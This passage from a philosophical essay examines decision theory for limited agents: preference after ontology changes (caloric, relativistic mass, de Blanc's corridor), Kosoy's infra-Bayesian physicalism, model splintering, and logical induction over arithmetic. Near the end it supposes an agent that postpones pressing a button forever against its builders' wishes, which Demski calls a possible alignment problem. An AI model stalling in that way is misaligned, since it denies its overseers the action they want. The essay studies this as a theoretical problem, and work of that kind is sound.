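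London and Mohseni assume more than this. Their algebra is complete, and their axioms govern a ranking of all its propositions, which serves as a benchmark for an agent without limits. If this ranking obeys all of Bolker's axioms, we can recover a utility function on worlds from it, except on sets of probability zero, as we did with the coin. So there is already a correct answer to whether the parts of A are worth 10 and 10 or 12 and 4. The critic is then right that the theory again relies on a complete viewpoint, even without atoms.

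However, the model works without the benchmark. It already allows the agent's value for A to change when she refines A, which couldn't happen if each of her rankings were the part of one fixed ranking that she had reached so far. We can drop the fixed ranking and keep the agent's probabilities, her utilities and her expectations about how they will change. The theorem about refining an act still holds, because its proof uses only these, but we can no longer use Bolker's theorem to derive her probabilities and utilities from her preferences.

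## When old concepts fail: preferences after a change of ontology

The arborist's concepts changed only by dividing into finer ones. After noticing the seeds and the rind, she could still rank "they divide the orange", which was true in the same cases as before. Concepts can also fail, however. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric that flowed from hot things to cold ones, but nothing in modern physics corresponds exactly to "this stone contains a lot of caloric".

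An agent's ontology is the stock of things and properties with which she describes the world. It can change in two ways, which we can distinguish by comparing her old algebra of propositions with her new one. In a refinement, some rule gives each old proposition its own counterpart in the new algebra and preserves "and", "or" and "not", so the new algebra contains a copy of the old one. In a replacement, at least one old proposition has no single counterpart, because there are either several candidates or none.

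### Two successors to Newtonian mass

In Newtonian physics, the mass of an object is the same however fast it moves, and its mass times its velocity is its momentum. In special relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass gives the momentum when we multiply it by the velocity, but it grows with speed v:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

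where c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a space probe with a rest mass of 1 tonne has a relativistic mass of 1.25 tonnes.

The philosopher Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass", and that the word partially referred to both. Other philosophers think it referred to rest mass all along.

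Suppose a Newtonian engineer wants a probe to have a mass of at least 1.2 tonnes. She assigns a value of 10 to "heavy" and 0 to "light". Then she learns about relativity. Relativistic mass is never less than rest mass, so she has three possibilities to consider.

| | P | des |
|---|---|---|
| both masses are at least 1.2 tonnes | 0.5 | x |
| only the relativistic mass is | 0.1 | y |
| neither is | 0.4 | z |

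If "heavy" meant relativistic mass, her old desirabilities require that (0.5x + 0.1y)/0.6 = 10 and z = 0. If it meant rest mass, they require that x = 10 and (0.1y + 0.4z)/0.5 = 0. She can't satisfy both pairs of equations, because together they make y equal to both 10 and 0. Once she chooses one meaning, she has an ordinary refinement like the arborist's, but averaging doesn't determine which meaning she should choose.

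For an algebra that contains only "heavy" and "light", either rest mass or relativistic mass gives a good counterpart in the new algebra. A richer Newtonian algebra has no counterpart there, because "mass doesn't depend on speed" and "momentum is mass times velocity" are both ⊤ in it, and no reading of "mass" makes both of them ⊤ in the new algebra.

### A corridor with an extra place

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers artificial agents that revise their models of the world. Suppose programmers want a machine to keep a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the motion of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic, or don't appear at all, its utility function no longer applies to the states in its new model.

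The programmers could avoid this by making the machine care only about its sensor readings, which it can keep describing in the same way whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers want the machine to change its surroundings, and the readings are only a proxy for that.

He proposes instead to translate each state s of the new model into a probability distribution φ over the states t of the old one. The utility of s is then an average of old utilities:

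U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all the old states t.

To find φ, De Blanc pairs it with a second map, from the old states to the new ones, and looks for the pair that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. He takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back. The closer this is to the new model's own prediction, the better the pair. He applies the same test in the other direction and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. He measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searches for the pair with the smallest total error, without using the names of the states.

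In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting values, and the best result was roughly as follows.

| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor |
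|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as de Blanc thinks we would intuitively expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the right end of the corridor has an obvious counterpart. The middle place of the new corridor has no obvious counterpart, because no place in the old corridor was two steps from both ends. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information, but his figures show that the middle place comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

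Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the old place 3, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different places. De Blanc's map would give a utility of 1 to the place next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left. That is a reasonable compromise if the agent has no view about which description mattered. If it wanted to be third from the left, perhaps because a lamp hangs there, the map gives the wrong place the higher utility. We could treat the engineer's problem the same way by counting the middle row of her table as half heavy and half light, which would make y equal to 5. Field's idea of partial reference may suggest such a compromise, but it doesn't require one.

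De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, the search takes too much computation for large models, and the agent's sensors and possible actions must stay the same. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. He also suggests that the agent might instead use a single model, with utilities given for only some of its states, and generalise to the rest. In Jeffrey's terms, the given utilities would form an incomplete preference ranking.

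His method can match states only because both models include actions and sensor readings, which a bare atomless algebra lacks. As we saw with the coin, all countable atomless algebras have the same structure, so there is always an exact translation between an old one and a new one. But there are many such translations, and the structure doesn't determine which is right. We can pair any old proposition with any new one, provided that neither is ⊤ or ⊥, and extend this pairing to the whole of both algebras. Even if we complete the two algebras relative to their probabilities and require the translation to preserve probabilities, we can still pair any two propositions that are equally probable.

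### Tables and quarks

Demski's approach might seem to make translation unnecessary. If a utility function applies to physical configurations of the universe, a change in physics changes what it applies to. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski instead starts from the agent's standpoint and puts tables and chairs on an equal footing with quarks, because the agent infers both from what it senses. An agent can therefore rank propositions about tables without first defining a table as an arrangement of quarks. Kosoy's review adds human welfare and paperclips as examples of things an agent might value directly.

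This works well when the new algebra still contains the old propositions. "There is a table in the kitchen" is true in the same cases as before physicists discovered quarks, and the new algebra only adds more specific propositions about what the table is made of. An owner who values the table at 5 can go on doing so. She may change her mind if she learns that its paint is radioactive, but that is ordinary learning, and she doesn't need to translate anything.

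Propositions that keep their meaning can also rescue preferences that depend on a failed concept. Suppose the engineer wants a heavy probe only because it will hit an asteroid and push it off course. "The asteroid misses the Earth" means the same to her before and after she learns about relativity, so she can use the new physics to calculate how likely each kind of probe is to succeed without deciding what "heavy" meant. She will find that relativistic mass matters because it determines the momentum. Since people want many things for the sake of something else, Demski's approach handles many apparent ontological crises.

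It doesn't cover every case, because high-level concepts can fail too. Imagine a couple on distant spacecraft who want to raise a toast at the same moment. In special relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, without either being mistaken. The couple's wish is about people and drinks, not particles, but it has no single counterpart in the new physics. They could toast at the same moment as judged from the Earth or from one of the ships, or when each ship's clock shows the same number of days since departure. If they wanted simultaneity for its own sake, Jeffrey's theory permits any of these preferences without selecting one.

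Caloric is a harder case because nothing in the new ontology is a candidate for what the word refers to. Someone who valued caloric for its own sake could treat "this stone contains a lot of caloric" as the contradiction ⊥, but Bolker's ranking excludes ⊥, so her preference would disappear. The axioms don't determine whether she should now value something similar, such as the energy in the stone.

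A defender of Jeffrey's theory could reply that a careful agent allows for such discoveries in advance. If the couple had given relativity some small probability, their algebra would already have contained the three kinds of toast, with a desirability for each, and the discovery would have been ordinary learning. De Blanc likewise imagines programmers who list a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the machine on. This preparation helps only with alternatives that someone has thought of. Nobody in Newton's time could have listed the three kinds of toast, and the couple couldn't have worked out which to prefer from a vague proposition such as "our physics is wrong somehow".

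### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy agrees with Demski that ontology is a real problem for utility functions on physical worlds, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which an agent constructs its propositions and how it updates their desirabilities when it observes something. It would also include proofs that the resulting theory gives useful guidance.

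The toast example supports this objection. The concept "at the same moment" survives the change if the couple construct it from readings of their own clocks, but not if they treat it as basic. Bolker's axioms apply to propositions the agent already has, so they don't address this difference. One can answer that decision theory has never been a theory of concepts, and that Savage didn't have to define an omelette. That is a fair defence of Jeffrey's theory as an account of coherent preference, but someone who gives this answer can't also offer the theory as a solution to ontological crises.

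Kosoy's other objection is that we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) let each hypothesis about the world have its own set of physical states, so one can describe particles and another quantum fields. The agent's preferences apply not to these states but to computations, meaning which programs the universe runs and what they output. The universe counts as running a program if something physical depends on the program's output. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025), a later account of the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9, which the universe computes if someone enters it into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform derives from each hypothesis which programs the universe runs. An agent that values diamonds would care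 about programs that simulate the physics used to define diamonds, and its preferences would apply to the same things whether it believed in particles or fields. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent's beliefs form a set of probability distributions, and it judges each plan by its worst expected result across that set.

This gives preferences a subject matter that stays fixed through changes in physics, which Jeffrey's theory lacks. However, it doesn't seem to settle what the engineer should want, because someone still has to choose the program that represents "heavy". A program that simulates Newtonian mechanics will give the wrong results for a fast probe, and programs for rest mass and relativistic mass are equally easy to write. In a comment, Kosoy explains that the theory treats computations as the correct ontology and has methods for translating other ontologies into it.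 When a concept has several successors, we still have to decide which of them to translate.

The 2021 version also forced the agent's preferences, in effect, to satisfy a "monotonicity principle", which says that running more programs never makes things worse. The agent could use the theory's bridge transform to establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal more computation. Since the agent judges by the worst case, an agent that wanted a program not to run would always assume that it was running, whatever the agent did. In Kosoy's example, a selfish agent can experience only a red room and a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome for it and having both the best, so it can't prefer red alone to red and green together. Nothing can be worse than death for a selfish agent, and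 no world can be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people seem able to imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They considered whether humans are imperfect physicalists, whether the theory was wrong, and whether we should accept the conclusion.

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes this restriction by using Kosoy's new bridge transform, which keeps only the most informative possibilities from the old one. Hypotheses can then imply that certain programs aren't running, and an agent can prefer that they don't run. The drawback is that narrowing the agent's beliefs can now add possibilities. If an agent is completely uncertain about a program's output, and its beliefs include no physical differences, it concludes that the physical world doesn't depend on the output. If it then becomes certain of the output, it concludes that the world does depend on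 it, which its earlier, vaguer beliefs had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix of this kind in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 post describes the missing connection with learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.

### Splintering

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI alignment, studies the step from one imperfect model to the next without assuming any final ontology. He calls it "model splintering" when features that made sense in the old model stop making sense in the new one.

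In *Technical model refinement formalism*, a model consists of features (such as temperature and pressure), environments (the combinations of feature values that the model allows), and probabilities for those environments. Like Jeffrey's theory, the formalism doesn't begin with complete worlds. A model can also omit some of the probabilities. For instance, the ideal gas laws let us calculate the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount, but not how probable any particular pressure is.

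When a better model replaces the old one, Armstrong maps some or all of the new environments onto the old ones. Those that have an old counterpart inherit its reward. For the rest, we look for a natural extension, which roughly means a simple one. If there is exactly one, the old reward function carries over to the new model, and otherwise it splinters. (Armstrong counts every such improvement as a "refinement", including those that we have been calling replacements.)

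The engineer's preference splinters in this sense. At 30 kilometres per second, about the Earth's orbital speed, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by five parts in a billion. For practical purposes, slow probes therefore have counterparts in her old physics, and she can still rank them as before. Using rest mass or relativistic mass would each be a simple way to extend her ranking to fast probes, but the two give different rankings for the probe travelling at 60 per cent of the speed of light.

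A replacement therefore needn't upset all of an agent's preferences at once. A machine in the engineer's position could work out which action ranks best under each natural extension, act where the extensions agree, and ask someone or proceed cautiously where they don't. De Blanc's averages would hide this disagreement, because a utility of 5 might mean either that the agent is sure the outcome is mediocre or that the outcome is excellent under one translation and worthless under another.

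Armstrong does not define "natural" exactly in his post. If any extension counted as natural, we could assign whatever values we liked to the new environments, and every change that added environments would splinter the reward function. If we demanded too much simplicity, we might choose rest mass merely because its formula is shorter. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong, argue in their primer *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that AI alignment requires concept extrapolation, the ability to extend a concept or goal safely from the context in which someone defined it to a more general one. This ability must involve more than coherence, since both ways of extending the engineer's preferences can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms.

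## Sentences of arithmetic: a reasoner who does not know what follows

The engineer didn't know which of her new propositions matched "the probe is heavy". In arithmetic, a reasoner can be uncertain even when her concepts stay the same. The 87,653rd digit of π follows from the definition of π, so someone who knows the definition can find the digit without further evidence, given enough time. The sentences of arithmetic form an atomless algebra, but limited reasoners can't always tell which sentences follow from which. This limits how much Demski's move from worlds to propositions helps them.

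### Dividing every consistent sentence

Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms about the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. Call a sentence provable if it follows from these axioms, and refutable if its negation does. We assume that the axioms are true, so no sentence is both provable and refutable. If we count two sentences as the same proposition whenever their equivalence is provable, we get a Boolean algebra in which ⊤ contains all the provable sentences and ⊥ all the refutable ones. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both provable, so they are the same proposition.

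The proof that this algebra has no atoms uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, for any consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there is a sentence R that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

Let A be any sentence other than ⊥. Peano arithmetic with A as an extra axiom is consistent, and a program can still list its axioms, so it leaves some sentence R undecided. If A ∧ R were ⊥, the theory would refute R, and if A ∧ ¬R were ⊥, it would prove R. So R divides A into two parts, A ∧ R and A ∧ ¬R, neither of which is ⊥.

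Rosser chose for R a sentence that amounts to "every proof of this sentence is longer than some refutation of it". Suppose the theory had a proof of R. Since the theory is consistent, R would have no refutation, and the theory would prove that none of the finitely many strings of symbols shorter than the proof is one. It would therefore prove that R has a proof with no shorter refutation, which is what ¬R states. Suppose instead that the theory had a refutation of R. By the same kind of finite check, the theory would prove that every proof of R is longer than this refutation, and so would prove R. Both cases contradict the theory's consistency.

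There are only countably many sentences, so this algebra has the same structure as the one for finitely many coin tosses, and it isn't complete either. Its worlds, in Stone's sense, are the consistent theories that extend Peano arithmetic and settle every sentence. No program can list the sentences of any such theory, because by the Gödel–Rosser theorem the theory would then leave some sentence open.

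### Betting on a digit of π

The example of the 87,653rd digit comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a student hasn't calculated this digit and will win 100 if it is a 7 and nothing otherwise. She would naturally give "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 100, and its negation a desirability of 0, so her prospects are worth 10.

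The algebra of arithmetic cannot represent these numbers, including the value of 10 for her prospects. We can calculate the digit within Peano arithmetic, so "the digit is a 7" is already either ⊤ or ⊥. If it is ⊤, it has probability 1, her prospects are worth 100, and her ranking does not include its negation. If it is ⊥, her prospects are worth 0.

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because the theory describes only reasoners who know everything that follows from what they know. The statistician I. J. Good pointed it out for probability theory in 1950. Endless division doesn't help, because no proof can settle the sentences that divide ⊤, whereas the student is unsure about a sentence that a computer could settle.

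Any program that assigns a desirability to every sentence other than ⊥, and gives equivalent sentences the same desirability, must give all these sentences the same desirability. She could use such a program without knowing which sentences are equivalent, but it would be useless to her. Suppose instead that a program meeting both conditions gives some of these sentences different desirabilities. Then some sentence A differs in value from ⊤. Let A be worth 5 and ⊤ be worth 0.

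For any sentence φ, consider the sentence "if φ, then A". If φ is provable, this is equivalent to A and worth 5. If φ is refutable, it is equivalent to ⊤ and worth 0. It is never ⊥, because A entails it, so the program always gives it a value. We could therefore use the program to sort all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in one group and every refutable sentence in the other. (It wouldn't matter where the undecided ones went.)

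No program can sort every sentence of arithmetic into two groups so that all the provable sentences are in one and all the refutable sentences are in the other. If one could, we could write another program, Q, that uses it to sort the sentence "Q prints 0". Q prints 1 if the sentence is put in the group with the provable ones, and 0 otherwise. Since Q stops, we can prove what it prints by following its steps. So the sentence is refutable if it was put with the provable ones and provable if it was put in the other group, which means the sorting program got it wrong in either case.

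With the button, some simple probabilities let the agent calculate its values, but no choice of probabilities helps with the sentences of arithmetic. If a program computes an agent's preferences over all these sentences, the agent either is indifferent between all of them or sometimes values equivalent sentences differently. For a finite list of sentences, a correct table of values exists and a program could contain it, but no general method can produce the table.

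Theories with complete worlds have the same problem, because the 87,653rd digit is the same in every consistent world. Removing the worlds does not solve the problem, since it arises when we count equivalent sentences as one proposition.

### Merging sentences as the proofs arrive

A weaker standard of equivalence lets the student distinguish more sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as built with "and", "or" and "not" from prime sentences, whose internal structure they ignore. They call an assignment of truth and falsity "propositionally consistent" if it respects these three connectives. Such an assignment may still make "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" both true, because a truth table doesn't show the conflict.

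Suppose we count sentences as the same proposition only when a truth table shows that they are equivalent. "The digit is a 7" is then neither ⊤ nor ⊥. A program can check whether two sentences are equivalent, although with 30 prime sentences the table has about a billion rows. This algebra is also atomless, because any sentence contains only finitely many prime sentences and we can divide it by one that it doesn't contain, just as we divided propositions about a coin by a further toss.

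When the student proves a theorem, she can discard the assignments that make it false, and some sentences she had treated as different become equivalent. This merges propositions in her algebra, whereas the arborist's algebra changed by dividing them. After any finite number of theorems, the student's algebra is still countable and atomless, so it has the same structure as it had before she proved anything, and as the algebra of arithmetic. We therefore can't tell from its structure how much she has worked out.

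### Prices instead of probabilities

*Logical Induction* uses a market to describe what she should believe in the meantime. On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 for a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list, which on day n might contain, for example, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

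Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every propositionally consistent assignment of truth values that makes the theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit her prices with an efficiently computable strategy, meaning one for which the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

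Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has never risked more than 15. From then on every share is certainly worth 1, so the trader gains 0.5 on each share bought, and the profit grows without limit as the buying continues.

A trader can also profit when equivalent sentences have different prices. If φ costs 0.3 and ¬¬φ costs 0.5, a trader can buy 0.2 shares of φ and sell 0.2 shares of ¬¬φ, gaining 0.04. The two holdings cancel out whether φ is true or false. If the gap never closed, the trader could repeat this every day.

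The sentences don't have to be provable. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 0.2 and ten in ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the theorem is on the list, the holdings are worth at least 10 under every remaining assignment. If shares had value only after a proof, these would be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that such a market would price a sentence's provability, not the sentence itself. An undecided sentence and its negation would both be worth 0, whereas valuing shares by propositionally consistent assignments makes the two prices add up to 1 in the limit.

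The criterion weakens de Finetti's test for a bookmaker's odds. Under de Finetti's test, anyone who knows a single logical fact that the bookmaker hasn't worked out can guarantee a profit, so only a logically omniscient bookmaker is safe. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to efficient traders.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. They require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one does neither at some price in between. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices that leave the combined trader nothing to gain.

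### Prices in the limit

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying it low and selling it high. In the limit, provable sentences have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and the price of a disjunction of two incompatible sentences is the sum of their prices. The limiting prices, P∞, are therefore a probability on the algebra of arithmetic.

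P∞ is also positive for every sentence that isn't refutable, so only ⊥ has probability zero, as in Bolker's theorem. A trader with 1 to spend could buy a share in φ when its price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would collect more and more shares without ever spending more than 1. Since φ isn't refutable, there would always be an assignment that made every share worth 1, so the trader would exploit the market.

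Garrabrant and colleagues prove something stronger about infinite lists of axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with Peano arithmetic, the limiting probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of them stay above some positive number. This has a consequence for completing the algebra relative to P∞. When an agent suspected that her coin had heads on both sides, completing her algebra turned "every toss lands heads" into an atom. A theory whose axioms a program can list can't become an atom in this way. The Gödel–Rosser theorem supplies a sentence that divides it, a program can list the axioms of each part, and so each part has positive probability. (The argument doesn't cover theories that no program can list.)

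No program can compute P∞, because it could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. A program can compute only each day's prices. By the same argument, on every day some equivalent sentences have different prices, unless all sentences have the same price that day. The reasoner's prices become coherent only in the limit.

The reasoner can still assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before she has proofs of them. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each run takes far longer than the last. A logical inductor eventually learns to give "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 1 by day n, without waiting for the run to finish. Its probabilities for the three separate outputs also eventually add up to about 1.

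A logical inductor arrives at the student's 0.1 in the same way. Suppose a sequence of digits of π is so far out that nobody can calculate them in time, and no efficient method predicts them. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth of these digits is a 7" then approaches 0.1 as n grows. The probability of each such sentence later goes to 0 or 1, when the calculation is finished.

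But these results concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long it takes. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 alone, the reasoner would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine what the student should believe about the 87,653rd digit today. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical and that it doesn't select which questions to work on.

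### Values as logically uncertain variables

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes using logical induction for values as well as beliefs. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a logically uncertain variable, which is a description that provably fits exactly one number, although the agent may not know which. An example is "1 if there are infinitely many twin primes, and 0 if not".

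We calculate the expected value of a variable X between 0 and 1 by averaging the prices of sentences about how large it is. On day 4, the sentences are "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4". If their prices are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected value is 0.5. The average always lies between 0 and 1, even if the agent hasn't yet realised that X has only one value. These expected values converge as the prices do.

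Demski writes that this replaces the idea of a utility function entirely, which is true on any particular day. In the limit, however, the expected value of X is its ordinary average over the complete theories that extend Peano arithmetic, weighted by P∞. Those theories are the worlds of this algebra, so X becomes a utility function on worlds, even though the agent has never had to evaluate a world.

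We could define the desirability of a sentence as the expected value of X given that sentence, but this is unreliable in the short run. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who, on day 17, assigns probability 0.12 to "φ and ψ" and 0.01 to ψ, because she hasn't yet learned how "and" works with these two sentences. The usual ratio would give φ a probability of 12 given ψ, so they cap it at 1.

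A suitable variable for the button example equals 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 if it never is. The variable provably takes one of these two values, and the agent can convert its expected value to the original scale of 10 and −10. The agent can even form an estimate in Kosoy's example, where a random program presses the button if it halts. It weights its price for "this program halts" by the probability of each program and adds up the results.

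That estimate is too high in the limit. If a program halts, there is a proof that it does, so the price of "this program halts" converges to 1. But some programs run forever even though no proof shows that they do. For these programs the sentence can't be refuted, so its limiting price stays above 0, and the agent continues to give some probability to a press that will never come.

### Why the agent might still wait for ever

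The agent can make the same mistake about its own behavior. When it gained nothing by waiting, any doubt was enough to make it press at once. But Demski warns that an agent that gains something by waiting could put off pressing forever.

For example, suppose that each morning the agent values a free day today at 1, plus 10 if it eventually presses or −10 if it never does. If it assigns probability 0.96 to "I will press eventually", waiting is worth 1 + 9.6 − 0.4 = 10.2 and pressing now is worth 10, so it waits. If the probability settles at 0.96, it waits for ever.

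There may be no trader who can correct this belief. A trader who sells shares in "I will press eventually" is right, but unless a proof appears that the agent never presses, there is always an assignment in which it presses later. Under that assignment the trader owes 1 on every share sold. The trader's possible losses therefore grow without limit, so the trader doesn't count as exploiting the market. Demski compares the agent's belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but which the axioms can't rule out. In this comparison, the agent expects to press on a day that comes after all the ordinary days.

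The example depends on the benefit being equally large every morning. Suppose instead that the agent has the fixed utility from the earlier example, in which a first press on day n is worth 10 − 1/2ⁿ and never pressing is worth −10. If it never pressed, "I never press" would be true and so not refutable, and its price would settle at some positive number, say 0.001. Waiting would then be worth at most 9.98, but pressing from day 6 onwards is worth at least 9.984, so the agent would press once the price had settled.

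This result assumes that the agent takes the value of pressing directly from the description of its payoffs. If it has to estimate that value from prices conditional on the sentence "I press today", the estimate may be badly wrong. The longer the agent waits, the less likely that sentence seems, and the estimate becomes a ratio of two tiny prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices conditional on an extra sentence, or on a growing list of sentences, form a logical inductor for the axioms with those sentences added. Their theorem doesn't cover conditioning each day on a new act that the agent then fails to perform.

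Demski left the technical version of his proposal to later posts. He describes endless delay as a possible alignment problem, since the builders of such a system might object strongly to the delay. Logical induction supplies two things Kosoy found missing, a language for propositions and a way to update expected values. But *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* contains no theorem about how well an agent would choose by them, and no counterpart to Bolker's theorem that would derive the prices and expected values from the agent's preferences.

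### Hacking's rule

The philosopher Ian Hacking had proposed a simpler answer in 1967. Ordinarily, if A implies B, a reasoner must be at least as confident of B as of A. Hacking relaxed this law so that it applies only once the reasoner has worked out the implication. Under the relaxed law, the student can give "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0.1 until she finishes the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider their approach close to Hacking's in spirit, but object that relaxing the law doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. If the student has proved only that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, Hacking's rule lets her give 0.91 to the 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. A logical inductor can't keep doing this over a long sequence of unpredictable digits, but for one digit on one day, logical induction is no stricter than Hacking's rule.

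Savage, also writing in 1967, asked for a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. Neither approach provides one, so the student still has no advice about whether a chance of winning 100 justifies an afternoon of calculation.

### Choices as programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) begin with choices instead of beliefs. Their agent has a finite set of tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and a finite set of simple choices, such as buying some shares. She combines tests and choices into short programs of the form "if t, then a, else b", and ranks the programs. Blume and colleagues construct states and outcomes from her preferences and the language of her tests, instead of specifying them in advance.

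The main axiom is called cancellation. It applies when two lists of programs lead to the same simple choices the same number of times, whatever the answers to the tests. The agent then can't prefer each program in one list to its counterpart in the other. With one test t, for example, the list "a" and "b" matches the list "if t, then a, else b" and "if t, then b, else a". So if she ranks a at least as high as "if t, then a, else b", she must rank "if t, then b, else a" at least as high as b.

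If she can compare any two of her programs, her ranking satisfies cancellation exactly when it can be represented by expected utility, with some set of states, set of outcomes, probability and utility. The states can be the combinations of test answers that she considers possible, so two tests give at most four states. These states are the atoms of a finite algebra, and they settle only the questions she asks.

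As with the civil servant, her preferences don't determine the numbers. If she ranks the four programs above in the order a, "if t, then a, else b", "if t, then b, else a", b, then any probability for t above one half fits. Her preferences don't determine the outcomes either. The proof first lets the value of a simple choice depend on the state, then redefines the outcomes so that this dependence disappears. Blume and colleagues therefore warn that separating beliefs from desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

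The theory deals easily with the student, because "The digit is a 7" can be one of her tests, and both answers are possible states unless she accepts an axiom that settles it. Blume and colleagues use the same freedom to explain an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. In it, 18 per cent of people preferred radiation to surgery when the researchers described the results by how many patients survived, and 44 per cent did when they described the same results by how many died. Someone who doesn't connect "90 of 100 live" with "10 of 100 die" can treat them as separate tests and still maximise expected utility.

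So far the agent must still recognise equivalences that a truth table would reveal. Blume and colleagues remove this requirement too. They fix a finite set of tests that may appear in her programs and allow any assignment of truth and falsity to them. If the set contains both t and ¬¬t, there are four possible states, including two in which exactly one of these is true. The same representation theorems hold, so she can value a program that depends on t more than the same program with ¬¬t in place of t.

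*Constructive Decision Theory* describes a limited reasoner without an atomless algebra, but it sets no standard for how she should improve. Blume and colleagues take no position on whether such mistakes are irrational, and they leave learning about new tests to later work. The trader who bought φ and sold ¬¬φ would eventually force a logical inductor to price them alike, whereas the agent in *Constructive Decision Theory* can value them differently forever.
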